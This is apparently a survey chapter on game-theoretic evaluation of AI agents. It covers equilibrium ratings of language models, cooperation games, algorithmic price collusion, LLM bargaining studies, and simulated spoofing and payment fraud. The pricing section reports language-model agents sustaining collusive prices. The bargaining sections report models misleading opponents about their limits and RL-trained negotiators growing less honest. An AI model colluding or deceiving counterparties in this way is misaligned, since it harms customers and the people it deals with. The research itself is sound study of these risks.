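The possible moves form a *response graph*, with a node for each pure profile and an arrow wherever one player can earn more by switching. The probability of moving from one profile to a neighbouring one is ρ(g) divided by the number of single-player switches available. With the remaining probability, the populations stay where they are. The *stationary distribution* of this process gives the long-run share of time spent in each profile, and a strategy's rating is the sum of these shares over the profiles that use it.

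In the buyer and seller example, the arrows form a cycle. With populations of 50, the shares are:

| Profile | Gain from the next switch | Share at α = 0.1 | Share at very large α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verify, honest | 1 | 46% | 25% |
| Trust, honest | 3 | 17% | 25% |
| Trust, overstate | 4 | 13% | 25% |
| Verify, overstate | 2 | 24% | 25% |

At α = 0.1, the populations stay longest where the incentive to switch is weakest. At very large α, every improvement spreads almost surely, so the size of the gain no longer matters. The seller overstates 37% of the time at α = 0.1 and 50% at very large α, compared with 20% in the Nash equilibrium. α-Rank therefore describes a particular evolutionary process, and its shares don't estimate an equilibrium mixture.

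Multiplying all payoffs by ten has the same effect as multiplying α by ten. *OpenSpiel* (2019), which describes the OpenSpiel software library, plots the shares against α so that users can see where the shares stabilize. *α-Rank-Collections* (2022) reports that, in practice, analysts look for the largest α at which the computer can still calculate a single stationary distribution.

That limit matters when the graph has several *sink components*, groups of profiles that no arrow leaves. In the changed concert game, the friends earn 3 and 2 if they meet at Bach or 2 and 4 if they meet at Stravinsky, and the Bach fan earns 1 from hearing Bach alone. Each meeting place is a sink. Either friend would lose at least 2 by leaving Bach, but the Bach fan would lose only 1 by leaving Stravinsky (from 2 to 1). As α grows, the process therefore spends almost all its time at Bach. Multiplying the Bach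 fan's payoffs by ten raises that fan's loss from leaving Stravinsky to 10. The smallest loss from leaving Stravinsky is then the Stravinsky fan's 4, while the same fan would still lose only 2 by leaving Bach. The process now spends almost all its time at Stravinsky, although the Nash equilibria are the same.

*Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (2019) describes an alternative that sets α to infinity and allows a small probability of moving against each arrow. If this probability is the same for every arrow, the two concerts get equal shares. The results of this version don't depend on the scale of the payoffs, but they also don't reflect how much payoff each mistake would lose.

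Because the ranking depends only on the directions of the arrows, an analyst with noisy payoffs needs to estimate which of two payoffs is larger, but not by how much. In the buyer and seller game, the smallest gain is 1, so every arrow is correct if all eight payoffs are accurate to within 0.5. By Hoeffding's inequality, 416 runs per profile are enough to achieve this accuracy with 95% confidence. In practice the gaps between payoffs are unknown, so the analyst can keep sampling each pair of payoffs until their confidence intervals no longer overlap.

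A single wrong arrow can greatly change the result. If a few unlucky runs make trusting an honest seller look worse than verifying, as in the spurious equilibrium described earlier, the cycle breaks. The profile "verify, honest" becomes the only sink, and its share rises from 25% to almost 100%.

### A game between two models and a prompt

Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, avoided the problem of impossible tasks by rewarding a player for choosing prompts that reveal differences between models. In their game, a "king" and a "rebel" each pick a language model, and this third player picks a prompt. A judge compares the two models' answers, and the king earns between −1 and 1 depending on which answer the judge prefers and how strongly. The prompt player earns the absolute value of the king's payoff, so a prompt that every model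 fails earns nothing.

The rebel earns −1 if it picks the same model as the king, and otherwise earns the negative of the king's payoff. Without the penalty for matching, both could settle on the same model, and the prompt player would have no reason to prefer one prompt over another. A model's rating is the amount the king would gain by switching to it at equilibrium.

The data were 500 prompts from the Arena-Hard benchmark and the answers of 17 models from 2024 or earlier. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged each pair of answers eight times, four in each order. On the original prompts, the equilibrium ranking was close to the Elo ranking, with a few models moving one or two places.

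Liu and colleagues then added copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro had done badly. With 250 copies, the model fell well down the Elo ranking, but it stayed first in the equilibrium ranking even with 500. When they made small random changes to the copies' payoffs, the equilibrium ranking was no longer guaranteed to stay the same, but it still changed much less than the Elo ranking.

In a separate simulation, developers repeatedly added whichever new model would get the highest rating. With Elo ratings, the models increasingly specialised in skills that the initial prompts over-represented, whereas with equilibrium ratings they improved across a wider range of skills.

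These ratings depend on which equilibrium the analyst selects. The game has 80 pure equilibria. The king picks Gemini 1.5 Pro in 32 of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in another 32, and Gemini 1.5 Flash in the remaining 16. Liu and colleagues also found 128 mixed equilibria with different ratings.

The selection method starts from an even mixture of strategies and gradually makes the players respond more accurately to payoffs until they reach an equilibrium. An ordinary even mixture would favour duplicates. With one copy of strategy A and three of B, for example, B would start with probability 3/4. The method therefore groups strategies with the same payoffs and gives each group an equal share. Of the 128 mixed equilibria, the selected one gave the highest total payoff when players were unsure which equilibrium the others were playing. That is a reasonable basis for choosing it, but a different selection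 rule could produce a different ranking.

Another weakness is that Gemini 1.5 Pro, the judge, rated its own answers and ranked first. Liu and colleagues warn against reading the results as an objective assessment of the models. The experiment is good evidence that the method resists duplicated prompts, but it doesn't reliably show which model was best.

### Deviation ratings

Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, found a way to get unique ratings without selecting a Nash equilibrium. They use *coarse correlated equilibrium*, a looser form of correlated equilibrium in which each player decides whether to follow the mediator before seeing its recommendation. The rating of strategy s for player i is the average gain from always playing s instead of following:

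rᵢ(s) = Σₐ P(a)[uᵢ(s, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(a)],

where P(a) is the probability that the mediator recommends profile a. The distribution P comes from a series of linear programs:

1. Find the distribution that makes the largest gain from deviating, over all players and strategies, as small as possible.
2. Fix the ratings of the strategies that reach this maximum.
3. Repeat for the remaining strategies until every strategy has a rating.

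Several distributions may satisfy these conditions, but they all give the same ratings. A duplicate strategy adds a condition identical to an existing one, so it doesn't change the ratings.

In the original concert game, where the friends earn 3 and 2 or 2 and 3 if they meet, the procedure gives the fair coin toss, which earns each friend 2.5. A friend who always went to their own favourite would earn 1.5, and one who always went to the other concert would earn 1. Each friend's favourite therefore has a rating of −1 and the other concert −1.5. The procedure doesn't have to favour either friend's preferred equilibrium.

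It does, however, compare gains between players, so their payoffs must be in a common unit. If the analyst multiplies the Bach fan's payoffs by ten, the procedure puts probability 3/5 on both friends going to Bach. Both concerts then have a rating of −1.2 for the Stravinsky fan, whose payoffs haven't changed.

Marris and colleagues tested the method on August 2024 scores from LiveBench, a benchmark with 18 tasks. In their game, two players each pick a model and a third picks a task. Each model player earns its model's score on that task minus the other model's score, and the task player earns the absolute difference. Because all the payoffs come from the same scores, treating them as having a common unit is easier to justify here.

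Averages and Elo gave nearly identical ratings. Deviation ratings tied four models with different strengths for first place. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was strong at code generation, Gemini 1.5 Pro at summarising, and GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B at other tasks. A tie is less convenient than a strict ranking, but it avoids picking a winner by weighting tasks arbitrarily.

### CoopEval: choosing a model to play for you

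In the evaluation games above, the players' aims come from the analyst's wish to compare models. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, rated models that play games with payoffs of their own. Each player picks a language model to act for it, and the model's instructions are to maximise its own points. The four games are social dilemmas, in which the players do better if they all cooperate but each has a reason not to:

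| Game | Each player's payoff if all cooperate | If all defect | Temptation when the others cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 2 | 1 | Defecting earns 3 |
| Traveller's Dilemma | 5 | 2 | Naming a price of 4 instead of 5 earns 6 |
| Public goods, three players | 1.5 | 1 | Contributing nothing earns 2 |
| Trust | 10 | 4 | The second player can keep everything and earn 20 |

The trust game has distinct roles. An investor decides whether to entrust more money to a partner, who decides whether to share the returns. The partner always earns more by not sharing, and an investor who expects this does better by entrusting less.

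Tewolde and colleagues then added four mechanisms that can make cooperation an equilibrium. In *repetition*, the same players meet again, with an 80% chance of another round after each one. In *reputation*, partners change but can see each other's past actions. In *mediation*, players can hand their decision to a mediator whose plan they know in advance. In *contracts*, players can agree on payments that depend on what each one does. The models propose and vote on the mediators and contracts.

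The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. Except under reputation, where partners had to vary, every combination of models played each game three times. Tewolde and colleagues calculated each model's average payoff against a uniform mix of models. They also ran replicator dynamics for 1,000 steps, so that models with higher payoffs became more common. The table shows the average payoff across the four games, on a scale where 0 means that everyone defects and 1 that everyone cooperates:

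| Mechanism | Uniform mix of models | After replicator dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's history only | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' histories too | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

With no mechanism, all the models except GPT-4o defected almost every time, and selection lowered payoffs further by removing the more cooperative models. With repetition, mediation or contracts, selection raised payoffs nearly to the level of full cooperation. This is encouraging, but selection only changed the shares of six fixed models. It couldn't introduce a new model or prompt that exploits the cooperators, so searching for better responses would be a stronger test.

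The choice of rating sometimes changed the order of the models. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen had the highest average payoff, 1.78, and Claude the lowest, 0.85. But Claude ranked above Qwen by deviation ratings, with an average rank of 2.7 compared to 3.5. The results varied widely across the three repetitions, so this comparison is better evidence that the pool of opponents matters than that Claude is the better choice.

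GPT-4o had the worst average rank by deviation ratings both with no mechanism (5.4) and with mediation (5.5), but for different reasons. With no mechanism, it cooperated about half the time in most of the games, and the other models exploited this. With mediation, it often did not delegate, even though delegating would usually have secured cooperation.

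## Pricing and bargaining between AI agents

In CoopEval's games, cooperation raised every player's payoff. Two competing firms can also earn more by cooperating to keep prices high, but their customers then pay more. Economists call this *collusion*, and they call it *tacit* when the firms never communicate. A buyer and a seller both gain from a deal at any price between the seller's minimum and the buyer's maximum, but the buyer wants a low price and the seller a high one.

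### Two firms setting prices

In *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, two firms repeatedly choose prices at the same moment. They see each other's past prices but can't send messages. In the version with language models, each unit costs 1 to produce, and the first firm sells

d₁ = e^(8 − 4p₁) / (e^(8 − 4p₁) + e^(8 − 4p₂) + 1),

where p₁ is its own price and p₂ is its rival's. The 1 in the denominator stands for customers who buy from neither firm. The first firm's profit for the round is (p₁ − 1)d₁.

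The competitive profit of 0.22 comes from both firms charging about 1.47, and the monopoly profit of 0.34 from both charging about 1.92. Independent firms have a reason to undercut the monopoly price, because a firm that drops from 1.92 to 1.70 earns 0.41 in that round, while its rival's profit falls to 0.22. Whether the cut is profitable overall depends on how the rival responds.

The *collusion index* puts the firms' average profit on a scale from the competitive level (0%) to the monopoly level (100%).

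In 2020, Calvano and colleagues showed that two firms can reach high prices using Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the long-run profit from each price in each situation and updates the estimates after every round. Collusion took about 1.5 million rounds to develop, and each firm's policy had adapted to one partner. When researchers paired policies that had trained separately, collusion faded at first but returned after roughly 40,000 rounds. If prices changed every 15 minutes, as they do on Amazon, 40,000 rounds would take more than a year. In 2024, Fish and colleagues found that language models also set prices above the competitive level.

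In most of this research, both firms used the same algorithm with the same settings, so the results couldn't show whether a firm free to choose its algorithm would pick one that colludes. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* models the choice of algorithm as a game and solves it.

### A trained policy and a speed of learning

The study first trained 500 pairs of Q-learning firms, which produced 1,000 policies. It then measured how much each policy earned with its training partner and how much it earned against a best response. Three groups of policies went into the game:

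- *Less collusive* policies earned little with their partners and were moderately hard to exploit.
- *Naive colluders* earned a lot with their partners but little against a best response.
- *Robust colluders* earned a lot in both cases.

Nine of the ten strategies combine one of these groups with a learning rate of 0.5, 0.05 or 0.005, which sets how quickly the policy changes during the game. The tenth is a policy with random starting estimates and a learning rate of 0.5.

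Because each strategy covers many policies, the study drew one policy at random for each strategy and simulated every pair from 100 starting points. It repeated the draw 40 times, so each average in the payoff table comes from 4,000 runs. If a draw paired two policies that had trained together, the study drew again, so any collusion had to develop between policies that were new to each other. The main runs lasted 10,000 rounds, or about three months of price updates.

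When both firms had a cost of 1, one equilibrium was for both to use a naive colluder with the fastest learning rate, and their collusion index reached about 70%. In a mixed equilibrium, each firm used that strategy with 49% probability and robust colluders otherwise, and the index reached about 50%. Based on the payoff table, the indexes over the whole run, including the rounds spent adapting, were about 50% for the first equilibrium and 36% for the second.

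The study also includes a *best-response graph*, which shows how well each strategy does against each opponent. The score of strategy u against v is u's payoff divided by the highest payoff that any strategy earns against v. For example, a strategy that earns 0.28 when the best response earns 0.30 scores 0.93. The arrow from u to v is weighted by the sum of u's scores against v over all 40 draws. Among robust colluders, slow learners generally did better because they kept a policy that already worked. Naive colluders did better when they learned fast, because opponents had less time to exploit them.

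Several changes weakened collusion. With only 3,000 rounds, the equilibrium put 83% probability on the slowest robust colluder and 17% on a less collusive policy. Lowering the firms' starting estimates, as if they expected less from cooperation, also reduced collusion. When the game allowed both high and low starting estimates, the equilibrium used only robust colluders with low estimates.

The results also depended on which algorithms were in the table. The study repeated the analysis with upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithms, which favour prices that have earned well or that they have rarely tried. In equilibrium these firms earned about 0.30, an index of 67%. But when the study added the randomly initialised Q-learning strategy, which had done badly against other Q-learning strategies, firms chose it with a probability of 48% in the mixed equilibrium. A collusive equilibrium among UCB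 algorithms may therefore not hold once firms can choose a different kind of algorithm.

### When one firm has lower costs

The study then gave one firm a cost of 1 and the other a cost of 0.8, which made them separate roles with different payoffs. In equilibrium, the high-cost firm used slow-learning colluders, 76% of them robust. The low-cost firm always used less collusive policies. Their average profits were approximately:

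| | High-cost firm | Low-cost firm |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive profit | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| Equilibrium profit | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Monopoly profit | 0.30 | 0.44 |

Both firms could gain 0.13 by moving from competition to monopoly pricing. The low-cost firm gained about 0.05 and the high-cost firm about 0.02. According to the study, the low-cost firm competes because it has more to gain from undercutting, while the high-cost firm protects itself against exploitation.

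The study concludes that collusion "no longer persists" in this market, and contrasts this with the index of about 76% that Calvano and colleagues found even when one firm's cost was twice the other's. But the profits in the table imply an index of about 28% over the whole run. When both firms have a cost of 0.8, the payoff table implies an index of 29% in the pure equilibrium and about 20% in the mixed one. Much of the fall from the original range of 36–50% could therefore come from lower costs rather than unequal ones. These indexes are calculated from payoffs rounded to two decimal places, so differences of a few points mean little.

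### Language models as pricing agents

The language-model version used GPT-5 mini, with equal costs, four possible prices and 50 rounds per run. Each round, the model received the market history and could write plans and insights for its next turn. The study created different strategies by changing the prompt rather than retraining the model. It varied the advice and included a record of earlier games against different opponents. These opponents included a robustly collusive Q-learning policy and tit-for-tat, which copies its rival's last move.

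The table shows the average profit of the strategy in each row over 40 runs per pair:

| Strategy | vs A | vs B | vs C | vs D | vs E | vs F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A:** predict the rival and respond; played tit-for-tat | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| **B:** no advice; played the Q-learning policy | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| **C:** guard against a best response; played the Q-learning policy | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
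| **D:** predict the rival and respond; played a copy of itself | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| **E:** guard against a best response; played a copy of itself | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| **F:** no advice; no earlier games | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

A and B are best responses to each other, so it is an equilibrium for one firm to use A and the other B. Both then earn 0.31. There is also a mixed equilibrium in which each firm uses A 44% of the time and B 56%. The difference between 0.30 and 0.31 is too small to measure reliably with 40 runs, but both firms earn well above the competitive profit in every combination of A and B.

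F can exploit A, earning 0.25 while A earns 0.23. This pairing isn't stable, because the firm using F would earn 0.31 by switching to B. After a price war broke out, most strategies stayed competitive, but A kept trying higher prices and gradually restored cooperation with some opponents, including B.

Competition is almost stable too. Two firms that both use F earn 0.23 each, and no strategy in the table earns more against F, so neither firm has a reason to switch, at least to the precision of the table. The results therefore show that collusion can last once both firms have chosen A or B, but not that firms would start there.

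A and B also had records of games against opponents that reward cooperation. F, which had no such record, usually charged the competitive price unless the run started with high prices. This differs from what Fish and colleagues found with a similar prompt. Their experiment couldn't be rerun because providers had withdrawn the older models. GPT-5 nano, a smaller model, mostly went straight to the competitive price.

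The study selected these six strategies from 24 combinations of model, advice and history. It didn't test language models with unequal costs or search for new prompts that might exploit the colluders.

### Buyers and sellers with private limits

In bargaining, each side has a *reservation price*, the most the buyer will pay or the least the seller will accept. The difference between the two is the *surplus*. If the buyer's reservation price is 60 and the seller's is 40, the surplus is 20, and a deal at 48 gives 12 to the buyer and 8 to the seller. Studies of language models in these roles have mostly compared average payoffs and haven't checked whether either side would gain by switching to another model.

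*The Illusion of Rationality* (Ríos, Manrique and colleagues, 2025) used these same limits, which each side kept private. It tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model played 120 games as buyer and 120 as seller, with 20 games in each role against each of the six models, including itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to earn more than its opponents in both roles. Claude had the second-highest payoff as a seller but was clearly weaker as a buyer, and GPT-4.1 mini did badly in both roles.

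Ríos and colleagues call these patterns "model-specific strategic equilibria", but they are average results, not equilibria in the game-theoretic sense. A buyer who uses Claude might well gain by switching to Gemini.

When each model played itself, the seller earned more if the surplus was small and the buyer earned more if it was large. The switch came at a surplus of about 50 for Claude and 65 for Gemini. One possible reason is that the seller always spoke first and often opened at a familiar number such as 50, whatever its costs were. Final prices followed these opening offers closely, with rank correlations of 0.78 for Claude and 0.91 for Gemini. If the opening price doesn't rise with the buyer's limit, most of any extra surplus goes to the buyer.

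### Choosing a model for each role

Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, ran a larger tournament with 15,000 negotiations. Five models played every combination of buyer and seller, including themselves, over the same 600 products. For 400 of the products a mutually beneficial deal was possible. Both limits were private, the seller posted the first price, and all the models had the same prompt with advice on bargaining. These are the results for the 400 products, averaged over opponents:

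| Model | Share of surplus as buyer | Deals closed as buyer | Share of surplus as seller | Deals closed as seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 98% | 77.0% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 97% | 72.6% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 94% | 49.6% | 92% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 94% | 57.7% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 86% | 57.6% | 95% |

Sellers took about 63% of the surplus on average, which Bergemann and colleagues attribute to sellers moving first. The choice of model mattered about as much as the role, and the two interacted. DeepSeek was the third-best buyer but the worst seller. Gemini 2.5 Flash was by far the worst buyer but did as well as GPT-4.1 as a seller.

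The behaviour behind these results also differed by role. As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its reservation price, while the others opened at about twice theirs, and it then made larger concessions than they did. As a buyer, it conceded the least. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer, which left it with a small share of the surplus and did not help it close deals.

As an illustration, these averages can be turned into a game in which a buyer and a seller each choose one of the five models. Assume that each model shifts the division of the surplus by a fixed amount in each role. Buyers average 37.1% over all pairings. Choosing o3 as the buyer adds 10.1 points to this, and facing o3 as the seller subtracts 14.1. When o3 plays itself, the buyer should therefore get 37.1 + 10.1 − 14.1 = 33.1%. The same calculation gives predictions for other pairings:

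| Buyer | Seller | Predicted buyer's share | Measured buyer's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | o3 | 33.1% | 32.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V3 | 48.4% | 48.5% |
| o3 | DeepSeek-V3 | 60.5% | 61.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | o3 | 10.2% | 11.6% |

The predictions are within 1.4 percentage points of the measured shares. In this approximate game, o3 is the best choice for each role whichever model the other side uses, so the only equilibrium is o3 against o3. In that equilibrium, the buyer gets about 32% of the surplus and the seller 68%. The seller's share is above its 63% average because o3 adds more to a seller's share than to a buyer's.

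The seller's choice is fairly secure because o3 leads Gemini 2.5 Pro by 4.4 points as a seller. The lead among buyers is only 2.3 points, so small departures from the additive rule could make Gemini the better buyer against o3. The calculation also leaves out failed deals and the cost of running each model.

For the 200 products with no beneficial deal, the right outcome was to walk away. But when o3 was the buyer, GPT-4.1 sold at a loss in 11.5% of negotiations and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5%. When o3 was also the seller, it never sold at a loss.

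### Knowing the other side's limit

An agent that knows its opponent's reservation price should be able to make an offer just good enough for the opponent to accept. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) tested this with five models, each playing only against itself. A buyer and a seller bargained over cheap goods such as rice and soap for up to six rounds. In each round, both sides sent a message and an offer at the same time. If the buyer's offer was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint.

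Each model played 80 games in each of four conditions, or 320 in total. Agents who didn't know the other side's limit knew the range it came from. The table shows the average payoffs as shares of the surplus, with the buyer's first:

| Model | Both know both limits | Only the seller knows both | Only the buyer knows both | Each knows only its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.52, 0.48 | 0.70, 0.29 | 0.32, 0.68 | 0.53, 0.47 |
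| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.56, 0.44 | 0.69, 0.28 | 0.35, 0.64 | 0.52, 0.46 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.53, 0.46 | 0.66, 0.33 | 0.37, 0.62 | 0.49, 0.51 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.59, 0.41 | 0.33, 0.67 | 0.44, 0.56 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.56, 0.43 | 0.58, 0.42 | 0.35, 0.64 | 0.40, 0.60 |

The better-informed side earned less in every model. Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest this is because the uninformed side makes an ambitious opening offer and the informed side concedes towards it. When both sides had equal information, neither role had a consistent advantage, unlike in the tournament where the seller moved first. Simultaneous offers are one likely reason for this difference, but the models, goods and prompts also differed.

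When only one side was informed, most informed agents also misled their opponents about their own limits, but they gained nothing from it. GPT-5.2 rated how truthfully each informed agent described its limit, from 0 for outright lies to 4 for full openness even against its own interest. Every model averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, below the score of 2 for withholding information without misleading the other side.

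These payoffs come from each model playing against a copy of itself, so they don't define a game between different models. An informed seller that received 29% might do much better by holding firm, but the study didn't simulate that strategy.

### Training one side or both

Miceli-Barone and colleagues next used reinforcement learning to train a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to earn more, with two update rules, GRPO and CISPO. In one set of experiments, they trained only one role, which knew both limits, and kept the other role's model unchanged.

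Training the buyer lowered prices by about 45% of the surplus with both GRPO and CISPO, while training the seller raised them by 35% with GRPO and 47% with CISPO. The CISPO seller's average price was slightly above the most the buyer was willing to pay, so the buyer lost money on a typical deal. The trained agent became less honest in either role, although the reward depended only on payoffs.

Harder bargaining also reduced the share of negotiations that ended in a deal, by 13 percentage points with GRPO and 28 with CISPO. The CISPO seller got a better price per deal than the GRPO seller, but its average payoff rose by only 0.18 of the surplus, compared with 0.31 for GRPO.

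In another experiment, a single model learned both roles by playing against itself. Miceli-Barone and colleagues then tested it in either role against the original model. Their results are complete enough to build a small game in which each side chooses the original or the trained model. The table shows how much the price changed with CISPO when only the buyer knew both limits, as a share of the surplus:

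| | Original seller | Trained seller |
|---|---|---|
| **Original buyer** | 0 | +0.242 |
| **Trained buyer** | −0.048 | +0.215 |

If each side cares only about the price of the deals it makes, using the trained model is the dominant strategy for both. It lowers the buyer's price by 0.048 against the original seller and by 0.027 against the trained one. It raises the seller's price by 0.242 against the original buyer and by 0.263 against the trained one. In equilibrium both sides use the trained model, and the price is 0.215 higher than if neither did. The same choice is dominant in all four information conditions and with both update rules, although some of the differences are small.

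Counting failed deals changes the buyer's payoffs. Compared with when both sides use the original models, the buyer loses 0.23 of the surplus if only the seller uses the trained model and 0.22 if both do. So a buyer facing a trained seller gains only about 0.01 by using the trained model too. When both use it, the seller gains 0.15 and their combined payoff falls by 0.07. Both would therefore be better off keeping the original models if the buyer paid the seller between 0.15 and 0.22.

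Bergemann and colleagues also trained Qwen3 models, but against a fixed opponent. Imitating negotiations by DeepSeek-R1 roughly doubled the models' share of the surplus but made them close fewer deals. Reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1 then recovered many of the lost deals but reversed part of the gain in surplus share. Because GPT-4.1 didn't adapt, these results provide little evidence about a market in which both sides train.

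### Gains that neither side collects

When agents bargain only over price, the price affects how they split the surplus but not its size, so they lose surplus only when they fail to agree. In Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, agents failed to agree in about 6% of the negotiations where a deal was possible.

Contracts with several terms give agents more ways to waste surplus. For example, if fast delivery is worth $5 to a buyer and costs the seller $2, including it adds $3 to the surplus at any price. In *From Chats to Markets*, Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 160 tasks with terms like delivery times, return policies and the length of a lease. Each side's preferences were private. For each model, at least 91% of negotiations finished before the time limit, but the agreed contracts achieved on average only 57% to 67% of the largest possible surplus.

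Again, some models did better as buyers and others as sellers. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 45.6 out of 100 as a buyer and 37.8 as a seller, while Qwen3-VL-32B scored 23.1 as a buyer and 30.8 as a seller. Gemini's contracts came closest to the largest possible surplus on average, but still captured only two thirds of it.

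## Adversarial roles: manipulation, fraud and scam calls

Buyers and sellers can both gain from a deal, but manipulators, fraudsters and scammers gain by deceiving the other side. Their targets may respond by trusting less or paying for protection. Two studies of simulated finance measured these responses by solving the same game under different conditions, such as with and without a manipulator.

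### A market with a manipulator

*Spoofing* means placing large orders while intending to cancel them before anyone accepts them. An exchange's *order book* lists the open offers to buy and sell, so a large fake offer to buy makes demand look stronger than it is. If other traders raise their prices in response, the manipulator can sell to them at a profit and cancel the fake offer.

In *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, Wang, Hoang and colleagues (2021) simulated a market for one security with 28 or 65 ordinary traders. The security's value changes at random, and traders get a noisy estimate of it each time they arrive at the market. A trader's payoff is the cash from trading plus the final value of their holdings, which includes a private component.

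Each trader chooses from 11 strategies. Seven ignore the order book and aim for a random amount of profit within a set range. The other four learn from the order book by estimating the chance that an offer at each price will succeed, then choose the price with the highest expected profit. The spoofer exploits this estimate. A learner that wants to sell treats open offers to buy at or above a price as evidence that a sale at that price would succeed.

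The spoofer keeps a fake offer to buy 200 units just below the highest genuine one. Wang and colleagues assume that it can cancel the offer instantly, so it never has to buy the units. In this part of the study, the spoofer follows a fixed rule and only the ordinary traders choose strategies.

The study's 36 games combine three levels of volatility, three levels of noise in the traders' estimates and two market sizes, each with and without the spoofer. Wang and colleagues used deviation-preserving reduction to approximate the games with 28 traders as four-player games and those with 65 traders as five-player games.

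One of two tests of the harm from spoofing kept the traders' strategies from the equilibrium without spoofing and compared 20,000 pairs of runs, with and without the spoofer, using identical random draws within each pair. In the markets with 65 traders, the learners together lost 238 on average and the other traders together gained 40. The net loss of 198 is about half a percent of the traders' combined payoff.

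They then solved the games again with the spoofer present, so that traders could change strategy. Here are the results for four of the nine markets with 65 traders. Where the search found two equilibria, the table gives both:

| Market | Learners, no spoofer | Learners, with spoofer | Combined payoff, no spoofer | Combined payoff, with spoofer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm, very noisy estimates | 94% | 80% or 74% | 42,946 | 43,061 or 43,103 |
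| Medium volatility, medium noise | 56% in both | 52% | 42,807 or 42,745 | 42,624 |
| Volatile, precise estimates | 37% | 29% or 0% | 42,455 | 41,815 or 39,502 |
| Volatile, medium noise | 37% or 32% | 0% | 42,383 or 42,144 | 40,091 |

In the last market, the traders stopped learning from the order book altogether. Their combined payoff fell by about 5%, ten times the average loss with fixed strategies. Traders who ignore the order book are safe from spoofing, but the market then loses the more accurate prices and higher payoffs that learning usually brings. In the calm market, some traders also stopped learning, but the combined payoff did not fall. A comparison with fixed strategies can therefore understate or overstate the harm spoofing does once traders adapt.

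The search may have missed some equilibria, which could matter because equilibria of the same market can differ a lot. With the spoofer present, the third market has one equilibrium in which 29% of traders learn and another in which none do. Learners remained in most of the markets, though, so spoofing does not usually drive out the traders it depends on.

### Hiding part of the order book

To test a remedy, Wang and colleagues made the manipulator a player too. It buys early in the run, chooses whether to spoof, and sells later. With a fully visible order book, it always spoofed in equilibrium. In the calm market, the midpoints of the reported ranges imply that spoofing raised its payoff by about 127 and cut the combined payoff of the other 64 traders by about 432, more than three times as much.

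The remedy hides the best prices on each side of the order book. The spoofer must then either place its fake offer further from the current price, where it misleads fewer traders, or risk having to trade on it. In the calm market, hiding one price level ended spoofing in equilibrium, and 98% of traders still learned.

In the volatile market with precise estimates, hiding one level led to two equilibria, one without spoofing and one in which the manipulator always spoofed. Hiding four levels ended spoofing there, but it also made the order book so uninformative that nobody learned from it. The traders' combined payoff was then about 39,700, compared with 41,700 when the manipulator spoofed in a fully visible market. An analysis that held the traders' strategies fixed would have shown the effect on spoofing but not this loss.

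Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024) later found that spoofing is much less profitable and less harmful in high-liquidity markets, where traders can easily buy and sell without moving the price.

### Fraud in instant payments

*Fraud Risk Mitigation in Real-Time Payments* (Mayo, Grabill and Wellman, 2024) compared rules about who pays for fraud in bank transfers that arrive in about ten seconds. A manual fraud check takes five to ten minutes, so banks must rely on automatic checks, which are less accurate. The simulation has four banks, one fraudster and 200 customers who follow fixed rules.

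Each bank sets the largest payment it will send in real time, from 0 to 1,000 units, and how much it will spend on detecting fraud in these payments, from 0 to 3,000 units. Mayo and colleagues count 24 combinations. A higher limit attracts customers but also gives the fraudster more opportunities.

The fraudster impersonates customers. Its 12 strategies combine six ways of choosing a bank with two ways of choosing a payment type. It can target the bank with the highest limit, the bank where it has succeeded most often, or a random mixture of the two. It either attempts only real-time payments or uses standard payments when a real-time one is not possible.

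The four banks are interchangeable, so the game has C(27, 4) × 12 = 210,600 profiles. Simulating every profile 3,000 times would take over 600 million runs. Mayo and colleagues instead simulated only the profiles that came up in their search for equilibria.

A bank's payoff is

0.5D + 0.01V − αR − S − C − 0.2M,

where D is the deposits it attracts and V is the value of the payments it handles. R and S are the values of real-time and standard fraud at that bank, C is its spending on detection, and M is the value of genuine payments that it blocks by mistake. The *liability* α is the share of real-time fraud that the bank has to cover. The fraudster's payoff is the total value of its fraud.

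If α is zero, real-time fraud costs the banks nothing. A zero-sum model would count all fraud as a loss to the banks, giving them an incentive to prevent it that they don't have in this case.

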